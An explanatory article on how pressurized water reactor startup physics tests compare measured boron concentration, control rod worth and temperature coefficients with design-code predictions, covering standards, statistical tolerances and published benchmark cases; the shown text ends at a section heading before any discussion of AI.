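# Measured-versus-predicted comparisons in reactor startup physics testing, and what AI would need for the same check

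## What must a refuelled reactor show before it raises power?

A pressurized water reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in metal-clad fuel rods. Water carries the heat away, kept at about 155 bar so that it doesn't boil. Every year or two, the operators shut the reactor down and replace the most depleted fuel. Before raising power again, they hold the rebuilt core at a very low power level and run startup physics tests, which compare a few measured nuclear properties with values that engineers calculated beforehand. Agreement within set tolerances is evidence that the loaded core matches the one the safety analysis covered. Whether anyone could compare a new AI model's results with predictions in the same way depends on what makes the comparison work for reactors.

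### The chain reaction and how operators steer it

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons that can split other nuclei. Some of those neutrons leak out of the core, and other materials absorb some of the rest. Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan (2019), in *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook*, define the multiplication factor k as the ratio of the neutron population to the population one generation earlier. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself at a steady level and the core is critical. Reactivity expresses the distance from that state:

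ρ = (k − 1) / k

Engineers measure reactivity in pcm, or hundred-thousandths, so 1,000 pcm is 1%. The US Department of Energy (DOE) training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* gives the example of a core with k = 1.002, a reactivity of about 200 pcm. After 50 generations, 1,000 neutrons have become 1,105. A generation lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second, so if every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, the population would grow more than 400 million-fold in a second.

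A reactor can be controlled because certain fission fragments take seconds or minutes to decay and emit a neutron. These delayed neutrons make up 0.64% of the total for uranium-235 and only 0.21% for plutonium-239, according to the training text *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*. As long as reactivity stays well below that share (640 pcm for uranium-235), the reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, and power rises slowly enough for people and machinery to follow. Plutonium builds up in uranium fuel as it burns, so a core with used fuel in it has a smaller delayed share than a wholly fresh one, and the same addition of reactivity makes its power rise faster.

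Operators change reactivity slowly with boron and quickly with control rods. Boron, dissolved in the coolant as boric acid, absorbs neutrons evenly throughout the core, and operators dilute it over the months as the fuel depletes. Control rods contain strong absorbers such as silver, indium and cadmium. They move in groups, stay mostly withdrawn in normal operation, and go in together when the protection system trips the reactor. A rod's worth is the reactivity it removes. It depends on the rod's location in the core as well as its material, because a rod absorbs more neutrons where there are more of them. Rod worth therefore gives some information about the nearby fuel.

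Reactivity also depends on the core's temperature. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, captures neutrons at particular energies. As the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate faster and capture neutrons over a wider band of energies (the Doppler effect), so reactivity falls. Warmer water also lowers reactivity, because it is less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium-235 most readily. Both effects steady the reactor, because a rise in power warms the core and so lowers its reactivity. In one of DOE's examples, the water's coefficient is −8.2 pcm per degree Fahrenheit, so cooling the water by 5 degrees adds 41 pcm.

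Boron in the coolant counteracts this, because water expanding as it warms carries boron out of the core, and losing an absorber raises reactivity. With enough boron, warming the water would add reactivity instead of removing it. A freshly loaded core generally needs a lot of boron, so the temperature coefficient is worth checking at that point.

The last quantity is the shutdown margin. DOE's *Reactor Operation* (1993) defines it as the amount by which the reactor would be subcritical with every rod inserted except the most effective one, which the calculation assumes to be stuck fully out. A typical requirement is 1 to 5%, or 1,000 to 5,000 pcm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its reviewers examine how an applicant established the worth of that stuck rod, by analysis and by experiment. For a reactor at power with its rods out, the sum is roughly:

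shutdown margin = (worth of all rods − worth of the most effective rod) − reactivity that returns as power falls to zero

The final term accounts for the reactivity a core gains as it cools after it stops producing power. To illustrate with round numbers, if the rods are worth 7,000 pcm in total, the strongest is worth 1,500 pcm, and cooling adds 2,500 pcm, the margin is 3,000 pcm. If the real rods were 10% weaker than calculated, the margin would be 2,450 pcm, and normal operation would not reveal the shortfall.

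### Why each refuelling makes a new core

Fuel usually stays in a reactor for two to four cycles. Bays and colleagues reproduce a loading map of 157 assemblies, each a bundle of about 264 fuel rods. Forty-eight assemblies are fresh, 48 have burned for one cycle, 48 for two and 13 for three. No fresh assembly sits on the outer edge, where more of its neutrons would leak away. Engineers choose such a pattern so that the cycle lasts as long as the plant needs, no spot runs too hot, and the core stays within every safety limit.

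Nobody has operated the refuelled core before, so last year's measurements cannot simply carry over. Even the reused assemblies have changed. They have lost some of their uranium and accumulated plutonium and neutron-absorbing fission products, and many have new neighbours.

Operators cannot test directly whether the core is safe, because nobody would stage in a working power station the events that matter most to a safety analysis, such as the ejection of a control rod or a loss of coolant. Instead, a design code, the chain of programs that predicts the physics of a core, first supplies values to the safety analysis, which establishes whether the core stays within its limits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the same order in *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2022), where analysis determines whether the reload is safe and measurement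 then confirms that the analysis describes the core the plant has assembled.

In the foreword to its standard, *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2011), the American Nuclear Society says the tests aim to confirm "that the reconstructed core is the same as the designed core". ISO's slightly different aim is to confirm that the design and safety analysis accurately represent the reconstructed core. ISO's aim is better because it covers more. Even if a crew puts every assembly in the right place, the prediction can be wrong, and then the safety analysis does not accurately describe the core they built.

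### The five characteristics

ISO requires plants to confirm five characteristics by measurement.

Reactivity balance is the account of everything in the core that produces or absorbs neutrons. When the core is critical with the rods out, the boron concentration shows how much surplus reactivity the fuel has. The user's guide to the first edition of ISO's standard (2018) treats 50 parts per million of boron as equivalent to 500 pcm, or about 10 pcm per part per million. A concentration close to the predicted one indicates that the total quantity of fissile material and built-in absorbers is right.

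However, it is one number for the whole core, and an assembly in the wrong place may barely change it. The check on loading is the power distribution, a map of how much power each part of the core produces. According to ISO, if the measured map matches the predicted one, the core has very probably been built as designed.

Reactivity control concerns how the core responds when conditions change. The main evidence for it is the isothermal temperature coefficient, the change in reactivity per degree when fuel and coolant warm together. Capability to shut down is the strength of the control rods. Requirements to shut down are what those rods must overcome in a trip, chiefly the reactivity that returns as power falls. The shutdown margin is the capability minus the requirements, so an error in either can reduce it.

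The schedule in the 2022 edition runs from just above nothing to full power:

| Reactor power | Measurement | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Boron concentration with all rods out | Reactivity balance |
| Below 5% | Control rod worths | Capability to shut down; a first, indirect sign of the power distribution |
| Below 5% | Isothermal temperature coefficient | Reactivity control |
| 0 to 30% | Symmetry of the neutron flux, or a direct power map | Power distribution |
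| 30 to 50% | Direct power map, if the plant has not yet made one | Power distribution |
| 50 to 80% | Review of all the power distribution results together | Power distribution |
| Above 90% | Direct power map at full power | Power distribution |
| Above 90% | Reactivity difference between hot zero power and full power | Requirements to shut down; reactivity balance |

### Why some checks cannot wait, and others must

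The measurements below 5% power take place at hot zero power. Heat from the coolant pumps has already warmed the water to about 300°C, and the core is critical, but fission produces no measurable heat. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, has decayed away during the outage. This is as clean a state as a power reactor offers. ISO singles out these measurements because they confirm things that operators cannot adequately confirm later.

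The temperature coefficient is the clearest example of something to measure before the reactor makes power. Fuel and coolant share one temperature only while no heat flows between them, and at power the fuel runs much hotter than the water. Measuring early also gives the most demanding comparison with the operating limit, because the coefficient is most positive when the rods are nearly all out and the boron concentration is at its highest for the test.

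ISO's 2018 guide describes the low-power test as the only opportunity to verify rod worth, since no other operating measurement reveals it. The guide also argues for testing before raising power because that is when the plant has the most design margin if the rods have a problem.

Mapping the power distribution, by contrast, requires the reactor to be producing power. Some plants use detectors fixed inside the core, which may not be accurate enough for a complete map below 30% power. Until then, operators at those plants rely on weaker evidence. According to the 2018 guide, rod worths give minimal confidence in the power distribution, flux symmetry (a comparison of readings at matching positions around the core) gives good confidence, and a direct map gives the most. The guide calls for a direct map before the reactor passes 50% power.

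The shutdown requirements are verified last, because operators can measure how much reactivity the core loses between zero and full power only by taking it to full power. The measurement combines the effects of xenon, fuel temperature, water temperature and boron, but it is the only check on the calculated total. Operators therefore climb to full power having confirmed the rods' strength, but with only a prediction of how much reactivity the rods must offset to shut the reactor down.

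A refuelled reactor raises power in steps. In 2022 ISO added a clause under which testing should move to the next power level only after acceptable results at the current one. American practice is similar. At the McGuire plant in North Carolina, *Physics Tests Exceptions*, part of the explanatory text to the plant's technical specifications, lists boron concentration, rod worth and the temperature coefficient as the required tests for a reload. The results are to be approved before power rises further.

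### The standards and their reach

ISO keeps the list of tests short by leaving out any measurement whose result the plant could infer from another test, and any used only to calibrate an instrument or benchmark a computer model. It also requires both the measurement and the prediction to be accurate, because a large expected gap between them could mask a real fault in the core.

Most of this comes from the United States. In 1985 a working group of the American Nuclear Society issued a standard set of measurements, now ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, and the conference paper *Reactor Start-Up Physics Test Standards for PWRs* reports that nuclear utilities adopted it widely. Most of the people who wrote the later editions came from those utilities and from reactor vendors, and some were NRC staff. The 2005 edition dropped a separate measurement of how much reactivity each unit of boron removes and allowed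 a newer method of measuring rod worth. The 2011 edition added the reasons for each test. The current edition was issued in 2019 and reaffirmed in 2024.

ISO based its 2018 standard on the 2011 American edition and its 2022 revision on the 2019 edition, so the two standards agree in substance. Using either is voluntary unless a regulator or a licence requires it, and old editions stay in use. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power was still using the 1997 American edition when the American Nuclear Society answered an inquiry about the standard in 2018.

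Both standards cover reloads and exclude a plant's first core. They also leave some checks to other procedures, including rod-drop timing and visual verification that each assembly is in its place. Excluding first cores fits two assumptions stated by ISO. The first is that engineers use the same, previously accepted methods to design the core and to predict the test results. The second is that the core will behave within the range of past experience at that plant or its sister plants, and a first core has no past cycles of its own. The American Nuclear Society has written a separate standard for wholly new types of reactor, *Initial Fuel Loading and Startup Physics Tests for First-of-a-Kind Advanced Reactors* (2024).

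A reload may also fall outside past experience if it has new assembly designs, large changes in enrichment or different built-in absorbers, or if an unplanned early shutdown left the used fuel less depleted than the designers expected. In such cases, ISO advises the plant to review whether the minimum programme is still enough.

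## Where do the predicted values come from?

The design code that supplies the safety analysis also predicts the results of the startup tests. It starts from measured properties of atomic nuclei and calculates the boron concentration, rod worths and temperature coefficient that operators should find at hot zero power. *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling with DRAGON and PARCS* (Meunier, 2024) describes this kind of calculation using the open-source program DRAGON and the university-developed program PARCS, which the NRC also uses in safety assessments. It explains each step in enough detail to follow a prediction from start to finish.

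### From nuclear data to a boron concentration

The predictions start from a library of cross sections, which express how likely a neutron of a given energy is to split a nucleus, stay in it or bounce off it. *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (Nobre, Capote and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest edition of the main American library, with neutron data for 558 materials. Specialists write most of the entries by hand, combining the best available experiments with theory, and other specialists review and test the entries.

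These data still change enough to affect predictions. The developers of the new edition first concentrated on critical experiments, in which a small assembly of fissile material just sustains a chain reaction. Their first test version gave a reactivity for a pressurized-water fuel assembly as much as 600 pcm lower than the older edition that agrees best with operating reactors. That difference is equivalent to about 60 parts per million (ppm) of boron. Most of it came from the plutonium-239 data, which the developers then revised. The released edition is a compromise between matching critical experiments and matching how fuel behaves as it burns, so experience with power reactors already influences the data used to predict a startup.

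The library holds thousands of data points for each isotope, far too many for a whole-core calculation. A processing program therefore averages them into 295 bands of neutron energy, preserving the total reaction rate in each band.

DRAGON then models a flat slice through one fuel assembly at a time, including every fuel rod and guide tube, as if identical slices surrounded it on all sides. From the detailed pattern of neutrons in the slice, it calculates an equivalent uniform block in which the same reactions happen at the same overall rate. Only two energy groups remain, fast neutrons and slow ones. Meunier repeated the calculation for 25 stages of fuel depletion, varying the water density, boron, fuel temperature and presence of control rods at each stage. The results form tables from which the next program can interpolate. For one reactor's fuel, this took about a day on 25 processor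 cores.

PARCS assembles these blocks into a complete core, with 20 layers of fuel in each assembly and a layer at either end to represent the material above and below. In every block, the losses of fast and slow neutrons must equal the supply. In simplified form:

fast: −D₁∇²φ₁ + R₁φ₁ = (F₁φ₁ + F₂φ₂) / k

slow: −D₂∇²φ₂ + R₂φ₂ = Sφ₁

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the fluxes of fast and slow neutrons. The D terms describe neutrons leaking into neighbouring blocks, and the R terms describe neutrons lost from the group inside the block. Fission (F) supplies the fast neutrons, and the slow ones are fast neutrons that the water has slowed (S). The program searches for the value of k, the multiplication factor, that balances both equations everywhere at once. The leakage terms use the approximation that neutrons drift from crowded regions to emptier ones in proportion to the difference. This approximation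 is inaccurate close to a strong absorber such as a control rod, which is one reason for smoothing each assembly into a uniform block first.

A reload core contains used fuel, so the simulator also has to run the earlier cycles in which that fuel burned. It tracks how each isotope builds up and disappears, and moves the assemblies to their new positions at each refuelling. The total energy an assembly has produced isn't enough to describe its fuel, because the conditions in which it burned also matter. Water is about 13% less dense at the top of the core than at the bottom, so it slows fewer neutrons there, uranium-238 captures more of them, and the top of the assembly accumulates more plutonium. Absorber rods of borosilicate glass, which many plants put into fresh fuel, have a similar effect that persists after their removal. In Meunier's comparison for one reactor, leaving out the history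 of those rods distorted the predicted boron concentration more than any other omission.

Finally, engineers set the simulated core to the conditions of the test, with fuel and water at one temperature, no xenon, and the rods at a stated position. To predict the critical boron concentration, the program varies the boron until k equals 1. The other two values are differences between a pair of calculations:

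rod worth = ρ(rods out) − ρ(rods in)

temperature coefficient = [ρ(T + ΔT) − ρ(T)] / ΔT

The real core is never at exactly the temperature or rod position assumed in the prediction. ISO requires the plant to adjust either the prediction or the measurement for the difference and to document the adjustment. The plant must also keep conditions close enough to those assumed that the adjustment adds almost nothing to the comparison's uncertainty.

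Some parts of the calculation don't follow from physics. Meunier tuned the heat flow across the gap between fuel pellets and their cladding until the calculated fuel temperatures matched those in the plants' own reports. Meunier also found no theoretical justification for the weighting factor of 2.25 used in the treatment of the glass rods' history. Such choices are normal in engineering, but they mean that a design code's accuracy has to be established by comparing its past predictions with measurements, because inspecting its equations isn't enough.

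### Bias, uncertainty and the 95/95 limit

Every past startup has a predicted value and a measured one. The average of the differences is the method's bias, and their standard deviation is the usual measure of the method's uncertainty. Engineers can correct for a known bias by subtracting it from the next prediction, but they can only allow for the scatter that remains.

Suppose a code's predictions for ten startups differed from the measured boron concentration by +18, +5, −7, +22, +11, −2, +15, +9, +26 and +3 ppm. The bias is +10 ppm and the standard deviation is 10.5 ppm. If the code gives 1,310 ppm for the next core, subtracting the bias gives a best estimate of 1,300 ppm.

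If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true bias and spread are known exactly, 95% of healthy cores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 1,300, or ±21 ppm. Ten startups give only rough estimates of the bias and spread, so a 95/95 limit is set wide enough to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of all cases lie inside it. With ten cases, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.4, and the limit becomes ±36 ppm. With thirty cases and the same scatter, it would be about ±27 ppm. A one-sided limit, which has a smaller multiplier, is enough for quantities where only one direction is dangerous. For example, rods that are stronger than predicted do not reduce the shutdown margin.

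The arithmetic treats the ten errors as independent draws from one population, but they are not fully independent. Successive cores at one plant share about two-thirds of their fuel, and the same code errors recur in all of them. Ten cycles at one plant therefore provide less information than ten unrelated startups would.

ISO assumes that design and prediction use the same accepted methods and that the core is within past experience. If a plant designed its core with one code and predicted the tests with a better one, good agreement would be evidence for the better code, but the safety analysis would still depend on the other. Similarly, a bias derived from cores with 3% enriched fuel may not hold for cores with 5%, and the statistics would not show this, because the 95/95 limit covers only further cases of the same kind. Some plants use a long record to justify replacing a measurement with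 a prediction, within the range the record covers.

### How the codes perform on real reactors

Plant measurements are commercially sensitive, so few are public. The best-known set is BEAVRS, which Horelik, Herman and colleagues (2018) published as *Benchmark for Evaluation And Validation of Reactor Simulations*. It documents two cycles of a Westinghouse reactor whose owner remains unnamed. The core produces 3,411 megawatts of heat, and its first loading had nine types of assembly with three enrichments, according to *Prediction of the evolution of the nuclear reactor core parameters* (2023), which used it as a test case. BEAVRS includes both the design details and the measurements, so anyone with a simulation code can try to reproduce the measurements.

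| Measured at hot zero power | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical boron concentration, all rods out | 975 ppm | 1,405 ppm |
| Worth of control bank D | 788 pcm | 426 pcm |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient | −1.75 pcm/°F | −1.71 pcm/°F |

A baseline forecast with no physics in it, based only on the assumption that the second core would behave like the first, would have been wrong by 430 ppm of boron and would have put bank D's worth at nearly twice its actual value. But its temperature coefficient would have been almost exactly right. Agreement on boron or rod worth is therefore much better evidence of a working prediction here than agreement on the temperature coefficient.

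BEAVRS also has an anomaly that no one has fully explained. At hot zero power, the measured power distribution tilted by about 10% from one corner of the core to the opposite one, although the loading pattern was symmetric and simulations predicted a symmetric distribution. The leading hypothesis is that assemblies leaned slightly during loading, leaving a wider water gap on one side. The tilt faded as the fuel burned, which fits this hypothesis because fuel swells under irradiation and evens out the gaps. Horelik and colleagues provide data with the tilt removed, but warn that the correction may not be valid. A design code that assumes every assembly is upright cannot predict a tilt caused by leaning assemblies, however good its nuclear data.

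The reference data can be wrong too. In 2016 the benchmark's editors changed one of the second cycle's critical boron concentrations from 1,237 to 1,273 ppm. Until then, a code that predicted the correct value would have appeared to be off by 36 ppm.

Meunier tested the calculation chain against measurements from three reactors over seven cycles. For Almaraz 2 in Spain, the predicted boron concentration stayed within 40 ppm of the measured one through two cycles, apart from one point at the end of the first. For the first cycle of Fessenheim 2 in France, it stayed within 25 ppm. But a code can predict the core's total reactivity well and still get the distribution of power within it wrong. At Fessenheim, errors in the predicted detector responses had a standard deviation of about 6% during the first cycle, and individual errors reached 35% at hot zero power in the second. Meunier accepted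 the model for boron and rejected it for detector readings.

Rod worths for the first core of Almaraz 2, measured as the operators inserted one bank after another, came out as follows:

| Bank, in order of insertion | Measured (pcm) | Predicted (pcm) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1,394 | 1,471 | +5.5% |
| C | 1,192 | 1,239 | +4.0% |
| B | 1,964 | 1,942 | −1.1% |
| A | 1,253 | 1,338 | +6.7% |
| SB | 1,022 | 921 | −9.8% |

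All five errors are within the 10% range that an earlier analysis had assigned to the method. They also partly cancel, so the prediction for the five banks together is only 1.3% too high. That is reassuring for the shutdown margin, which depends mostly on the total worth. But the five errors have a mean of +1.1% and a standard deviation of 6.8%, and the one-sided 95/95 multiplier for five cases is 4.2. The resulting limit would allow a calculated worth to exceed the real one by almost 30%, mainly because there are only five values.

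The predictions failed for Turkey Point 3 in Florida, where most of the predicted boron concentrations were more than 50 ppm above the measured ones, and the excess was present from the start of the first cycle. Meunier narrowed down the cause using a second assembly code, POLARIS. With assembly data from POLARIS, the same PARCS model of the core showed no such excess. For a single Turkey Point assembly, DRAGON gave a reactivity about 1,000 pcm higher than POLARIS, which corresponds to the roughly 100 ppm of excess boron. The cause was a mistake in the chemical composition entered for the assembly. Meunier and Hursin (2025), in *Modeling, verification and validation of multiple PWR depletion cycles*, later published an improved analysis of six cycles at the same three reactors and reported reasonable agreement with the measurements.

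The Turkey Point error was an ordinary human slip that produced a complete and plausible set of predictions. It was exposed when the predictions were compared with measurements, and a comparison between two codes located it. If both codes had used the same wrong input, only the measurements would have helped.

All these public cases come from the first few cycles of reactors that started up decades ago, with fresh fuel enriched to little more than 3%, whereas most startup tests today are on mature reload cores. Nobre and colleagues' comparison for the Krško plant in Slovenia is closer to routine use. It covers 32 cycles of one reactor, calculated with CORD-2, the package that the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana uses for Krško's core design.

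CORD-2 uses a much simpler assembly calculation than DRAGON, in one dimension with 69 energy groups, and compensates with a single overall correction for neutron leakage. The researchers kept that correction fixed for all 32 cycles to compare three editions of the nuclear data library fairly. Because the correction normalises the calculations, it accounts for part of the average agreement on boron at hot zero power. The scatter from cycle to cycle and any drift over the years are therefore more informative than the average.

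The researchers attribute the scatter partly to the simplified model and partly to plant details that change between cycles and that the model leaves out. They also found a downward trend over the plant's 40 years, though it was slight compared with the review criterion of 50 ppm. In that time the enrichment rose, the loading pattern changed to reduce leakage, a new type of built-in absorber replaced the old one, and the reactor's thermal power rose from 1,876 to 1,994 megawatts. No single change was dramatic, but together they were enough that a bias averaged over the whole history would fit neither the earliest cores nor the latest, which is a reason to give recent cycles more weight.

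The choice of nuclear data library also changed the results. In a test on a single fuel rod, once xenon had built up, the 2018 edition gave a reactivity about 300 pcm lower than the previous edition, and the newest edition gave one about 100 pcm higher than the 2018 edition. At 10 pcm per ppm, a plant that updated its nuclear data but kept its old bias could introduce an error of 20 or 30 ppm, roughly half the tolerance, even though the core had not changed. "The same accepted methods" therefore has to include the data library as well as the program.

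The code predicted changes over a cycle well. With the newest library, the calculated fall in boron concentration from early in the cycle to its end exceeded the measured fall by only about 10 ppm on average. The code was less accurate for the step from zero power to steady operation, because it overestimated how much reactivity the core loses as it heats up and xenon accumulates. To the extent that the overestimate comes from heating, it is on the safe side for the shutdown margin, because it exaggerates the reactivity the rods must overcome in a trip.

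### Reactors without a record

A new type of reactor has no past startups to derive a bias from. The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, whose fuel was dissolved in liquid salt, is a well-documented case. It ran on uranium-235 from 1965 to 1968. Its operators then switched to uranium-233, which no reactor capable of producing substantial power had used before. *Zero-Power Experiments with 233U in the MSRE* (Engel and Prince, 1972) compares the experimental results with the calculations.

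| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium needed for criticality | 15.82 g per litre (revised to 15.40) | 15.11 g per litre |
| Worth of one control rod | 2,750 pcm | 2,580 pcm |
| Worth of all three rods | 7,010 pcm | 6,900 pcm |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient | −8.8 pcm/°F | −8.5 pcm/°F |

The original prediction of the critical concentration, made in 1967, was 4.7% too high, equivalent to about 1,700 pcm. In a pressurized water reactor, this would be an error of about 170 ppm of boron, more than three times Krško's criterion. Much of the gap had identifiable causes. For example, the reactor had run longer on its old fuel than the calculation assumed, and nearly 2 kg of the old uranium had remained in the drain tanks. By correcting for these causes, Engel and Prince reduced the difference to 1.9%, or about 700 pcm, with an uncertainty of 400 pcm. Their corrections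 were physically justified, but they made them after they knew the experimental result. The revised figure therefore explains the result but is a weaker test of the method than a prediction fixed in advance.

A more serious reason to be cautious about the agreement was that k rose by 0.029, or roughly 2,900 pcm, when Engel and Prince recalculated the same core with newer codes and data. That increase is four times the remaining difference from the measurement. The reactor was small and about 39% of its neutrons escaped to the vessel, so the result was very sensitive to how each code treated leakage. Engel and Prince therefore declined to draw conclusions about the uranium-233 data. They had only one core, so they could not tell whether the method was good or its errors happened to cancel. They could have learned which code was biased, and by how much, from a record of past cores.

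Measurement was also harder. The first reading of the temperature coefficient with the fuel circulating was −6.9 pcm/°F, more than a fifth weaker than predicted, because the salt contained gas bubbles that changed volume with temperature. The operators obtained −8.5 pcm/°F only after they could run the pump slowly enough to keep the bubbles out. A discrepancy is harder to interpret in an unfamiliar reactor because there is less reason to trust either the prediction or the measurement.

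As a partial substitute for operating history, the designers of the Enrico Fermi reactor, a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Michigan, based their rod-worth predictions on a critical experiment with a low-power mock-up of the core. Mueller and Branyan (1968), in *Calibration Measurements of Control and Safety Rods in the Enrico Fermi Reactor*, report that one of the two operating control rods was about 1% weaker than predicted and the other about 6%. The safety rods, which shut the reactor down, were about 15% weaker on average. They considered this satisfactory because the design had changed since the mock-up.

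That reasoning explains the discrepancy, but it also shows that the mock-up no longer represented the reactor. The outcome was acceptable because of the design margin. The specification required each safety rod to be worth at least 662 pcm on its own, and the three that the operators tested individually measured between about 810 and 970 pcm.

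## How are boron concentration, rod worth and the temperature coefficient measured?

Chemists can measure the boron in a sample of coolant, but no instrument directly displays control rod worth or the temperature coefficient. These and the other startup results come from neutron detectors outside the core and a small computer that converts their signal into reactivity. Several results also contain numbers from the design code that the measurements are meant to check, so they are not fully independent of it.

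### The order of the tests

Georgia Power's *Vogtle Nuclear Plant Unit Number 1, Cycle 4 Startup Test Report* (1992) describes a typical programme. On 19 November 1991, operators diluted the boron in the coolant until the refuelled core became critical. They steadied it at 556.6°F (about 291°C) with a boron concentration of 2,094 ppm. Control bank D, the group of rods that operators normally insert first, was partly inserted.

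The operators then found the neutron level at which fission begins to warm the fuel. The tests have to stay below that level, because above it the Doppler effect lowers reactivity whenever power rises, which would distort every reading. After checking the reactivity computer, the operators measured the boron concentration and the temperature coefficient. They measured the rod worths last because doing so meant diluting the coolant further, which would have disturbed the rods-out conditions needed for the other two tests.

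### How a neutron signal becomes a reactivity

The computer relies on the point kinetics equations, which describe how a neutron population changes over time:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β) / Λ] n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ / Λ) n − λᵢCᵢ

Here n is the number of neutrons, ρ the reactivity and Λ the average time between generations. Precursors are fission fragments that will later emit a delayed neutron, and engineers sort them into six groups by how fast they decay. Cᵢ is the number of precursors in group i, which decays at the rate λᵢ and supplies a share βᵢ of all neutrons. β is the total delayed share. The equations treat the core as a single point, which assumes that the distribution of neutrons across it keeps the same shape as the total changes.

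Given the reactivity, these equations predict the neutron level. The reactivity computer solves the reverse problem, using a formula that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *First Application of Large Reactivity Measurement through Rod Drop*, write essentially as:

ρ(t) = β + (Λ / n) dn/dt − (1 / n) Σ βᵢλᵢ ∫ n(τ) e^(−λᵢ(t−τ)) dτ

The integral over the past signal adds up the precursors left by earlier fissions, minus those that have already decayed, and so gives the rate at which delayed neutrons are appearing now. Whatever the delayed neutrons don't explain must come from the reactivity. If the signal has been steady for a long time, the last term equals β, the middle term is zero, and the computer shows zero reactivity.

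Before relying on the computer, the operators test it by pulling a bank out a few steps. In an example from Blake, in *Investigation of Error Sources During Core Reactivity Measurements*, the pull adds 40 pcm and the neutron signal climbs from 19% to 85% of full scale before the rods go back in. After a short settling time the signal grows exponentially, multiplying by 2.718 in every period T, and the period gives the reactivity independently of the computer's display:

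ρ = Λ / T + Σ βᵢ / (1 + λᵢT)

*Study of flux redistribution and shadowing effect in rod worth measurements* (Stefani, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of delayed-neutron data for a Brazilian research reactor. With those data, a reactivity of 40 pcm corresponds to a period of about 156 seconds, so the signal doubles every 108 seconds, slowly enough to time from a paper chart. In the tests Blake examined, the timed period had to agree with the displayed reactivity to within 4%.

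This checks the electronics but not the delayed-neutron data, because the period formula uses the same values of βᵢ as the computer. If every βᵢ were 5% too high, both results would be 5% too high and would still agree, and every rod worth measured afterwards would also be 5% too high. The values come from nuclear data and from the design code, which has to average them over a core containing both uranium and plutonium. According to *Control Rod Worth Analysis* (Edwards, 1990), the Texas utility TU Electric considered the delayed-neutron data in its newest code too uncertain to use and went back to an older set.

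The detector doesn't need an absolute calibration, since the neutron level enters the formula only as a ratio, but a constant added to the signal distorts that ratio. If the true signal halves from 20 units to 10 while something else contributes a steady 2, the reading goes from 22 to 12, a fall of 45% instead of 50%. Gamma rays from used fuel can add such a constant, because these detectors respond to them too. Blake simulated a core and a reactivity computer together to find out why some plants had recorded curved traces instead of the expected straight ones. A gamma contribution of just 2% of full scale reproduced most of the odd traces, though one remained unexplained. In that simulation, a true temperature coefficient of −7 pcm/°F read as about −3, and the reactivity change from a rod movement was about 13% off.

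The rod pull can expose this fault. The reactivity trace should be flat while the rods are stationary, but at the affected plant it kept rising slowly.

### The boron endpoint

The predicted boron concentration assumes that every rod is fully out. Operators usually keep the lead bank slightly inserted so that they can still adjust the reactor, and then correct the result. Withdrawing the last part of the bank would add reactivity, and it would take a little more boron to cancel it:

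boron with all rods out = measured boron + (reactivity held down by the inserted rods) / (reactivity per ppm of boron)

Boron is worth about 10 pcm per ppm, so if the inserted part of the rod bank is worth 50 pcm, operators add 5 ppm to the measured boron concentration. They can measure the inserted worth by pulling the bank fully out for a moment and reading the jump on the reactivity computer, ideally several times, or they can take it from the design code. In a clarification of its standard, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) accepts the predicted worth if the inserted part is worth no more than 200 pcm or 20% of the group's total worth, whichever is smaller.

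For Vogtle's bank D, with a predicted worth of 483 pcm, that limit would be 97 pcm, or roughly 10 ppm of boron. Even a 20% error in the calculated worth would then change the endpoint by 2 ppm, which is less than the uncertainty of about 10 ppm that Edwards gives for a boron measurement. So the endpoint is almost entirely a measured value, even though it includes a calculated correction.

Vogtle's measured boron endpoint was 2,112 ppm, and the prediction was 2,166 ppm. The real core was therefore less reactive than the calculated one by the equivalent of 54 ppm of boron. That difference was within a tolerance revised for cores with this much boron.

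### Warming and cooling the core

To measure the isothermal temperature coefficient, operators slowly warm or cool the coolant while keeping the rod positions and boron concentration constant. They plot the reactivity calculated by the computer against temperature, and the slope of the line is the coefficient.

The NRC's *Isothermal and Moderator Temperature Coefficient Determinations* (1985), a procedure for its inspectors, sets out the conditions for measuring the temperature coefficient. Rod position, boron concentration, pressure and flow must stay within set bands, and the water temperature must change slowly enough for the fuel temperature to follow it. Operators should avoid moving rods during the test. If they have to, they should do it in one steady motion and record the positions before and after.

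These conditions are strict because the effect is small. A 1 ppm drift in boron concentration, far too little for a chemist to detect, is worth about 10 pcm. Over a 5°F temperature change, that would shift the slope by 2 pcm/°F. A heat-up followed by a cool-down gives some protection, because the two lines should be straight and parallel.

At Vogtle the measured coefficient was +2.77 pcm/°F, against a prediction of +2.96. Warming this core added reactivity, as one would expect with more than 2,000 ppm of boron in the water. The plant's licence, however, limited the moderator coefficient, which is the effect of the water alone. Fuel and water warm together in the test, so operators cannot measure the water's share separately. They subtract a value for the fuel that the manufacturer has calculated:

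moderator coefficient = isothermal coefficient − fuel (Doppler) coefficient

+4.55 = +2.77 − (−1.78)

About 40% of the "measured" moderator coefficient is therefore a prediction. This mattered little here, because the limit was +7.0 pcm/°F and the core would have exceeded it only if the true Doppler coefficient were nearly two and a half times as strong as the calculated one. The accuracy of the Doppler calculation would matter much more if the measured value were near the limit.

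The Doppler effect makes the computer's output impossible to interpret at power. The NRC's procedure for measurements near the end of a cycle therefore uses changes in coolant temperature, boron and power, along with calculated Doppler values.

### Measuring a rod bank against boron

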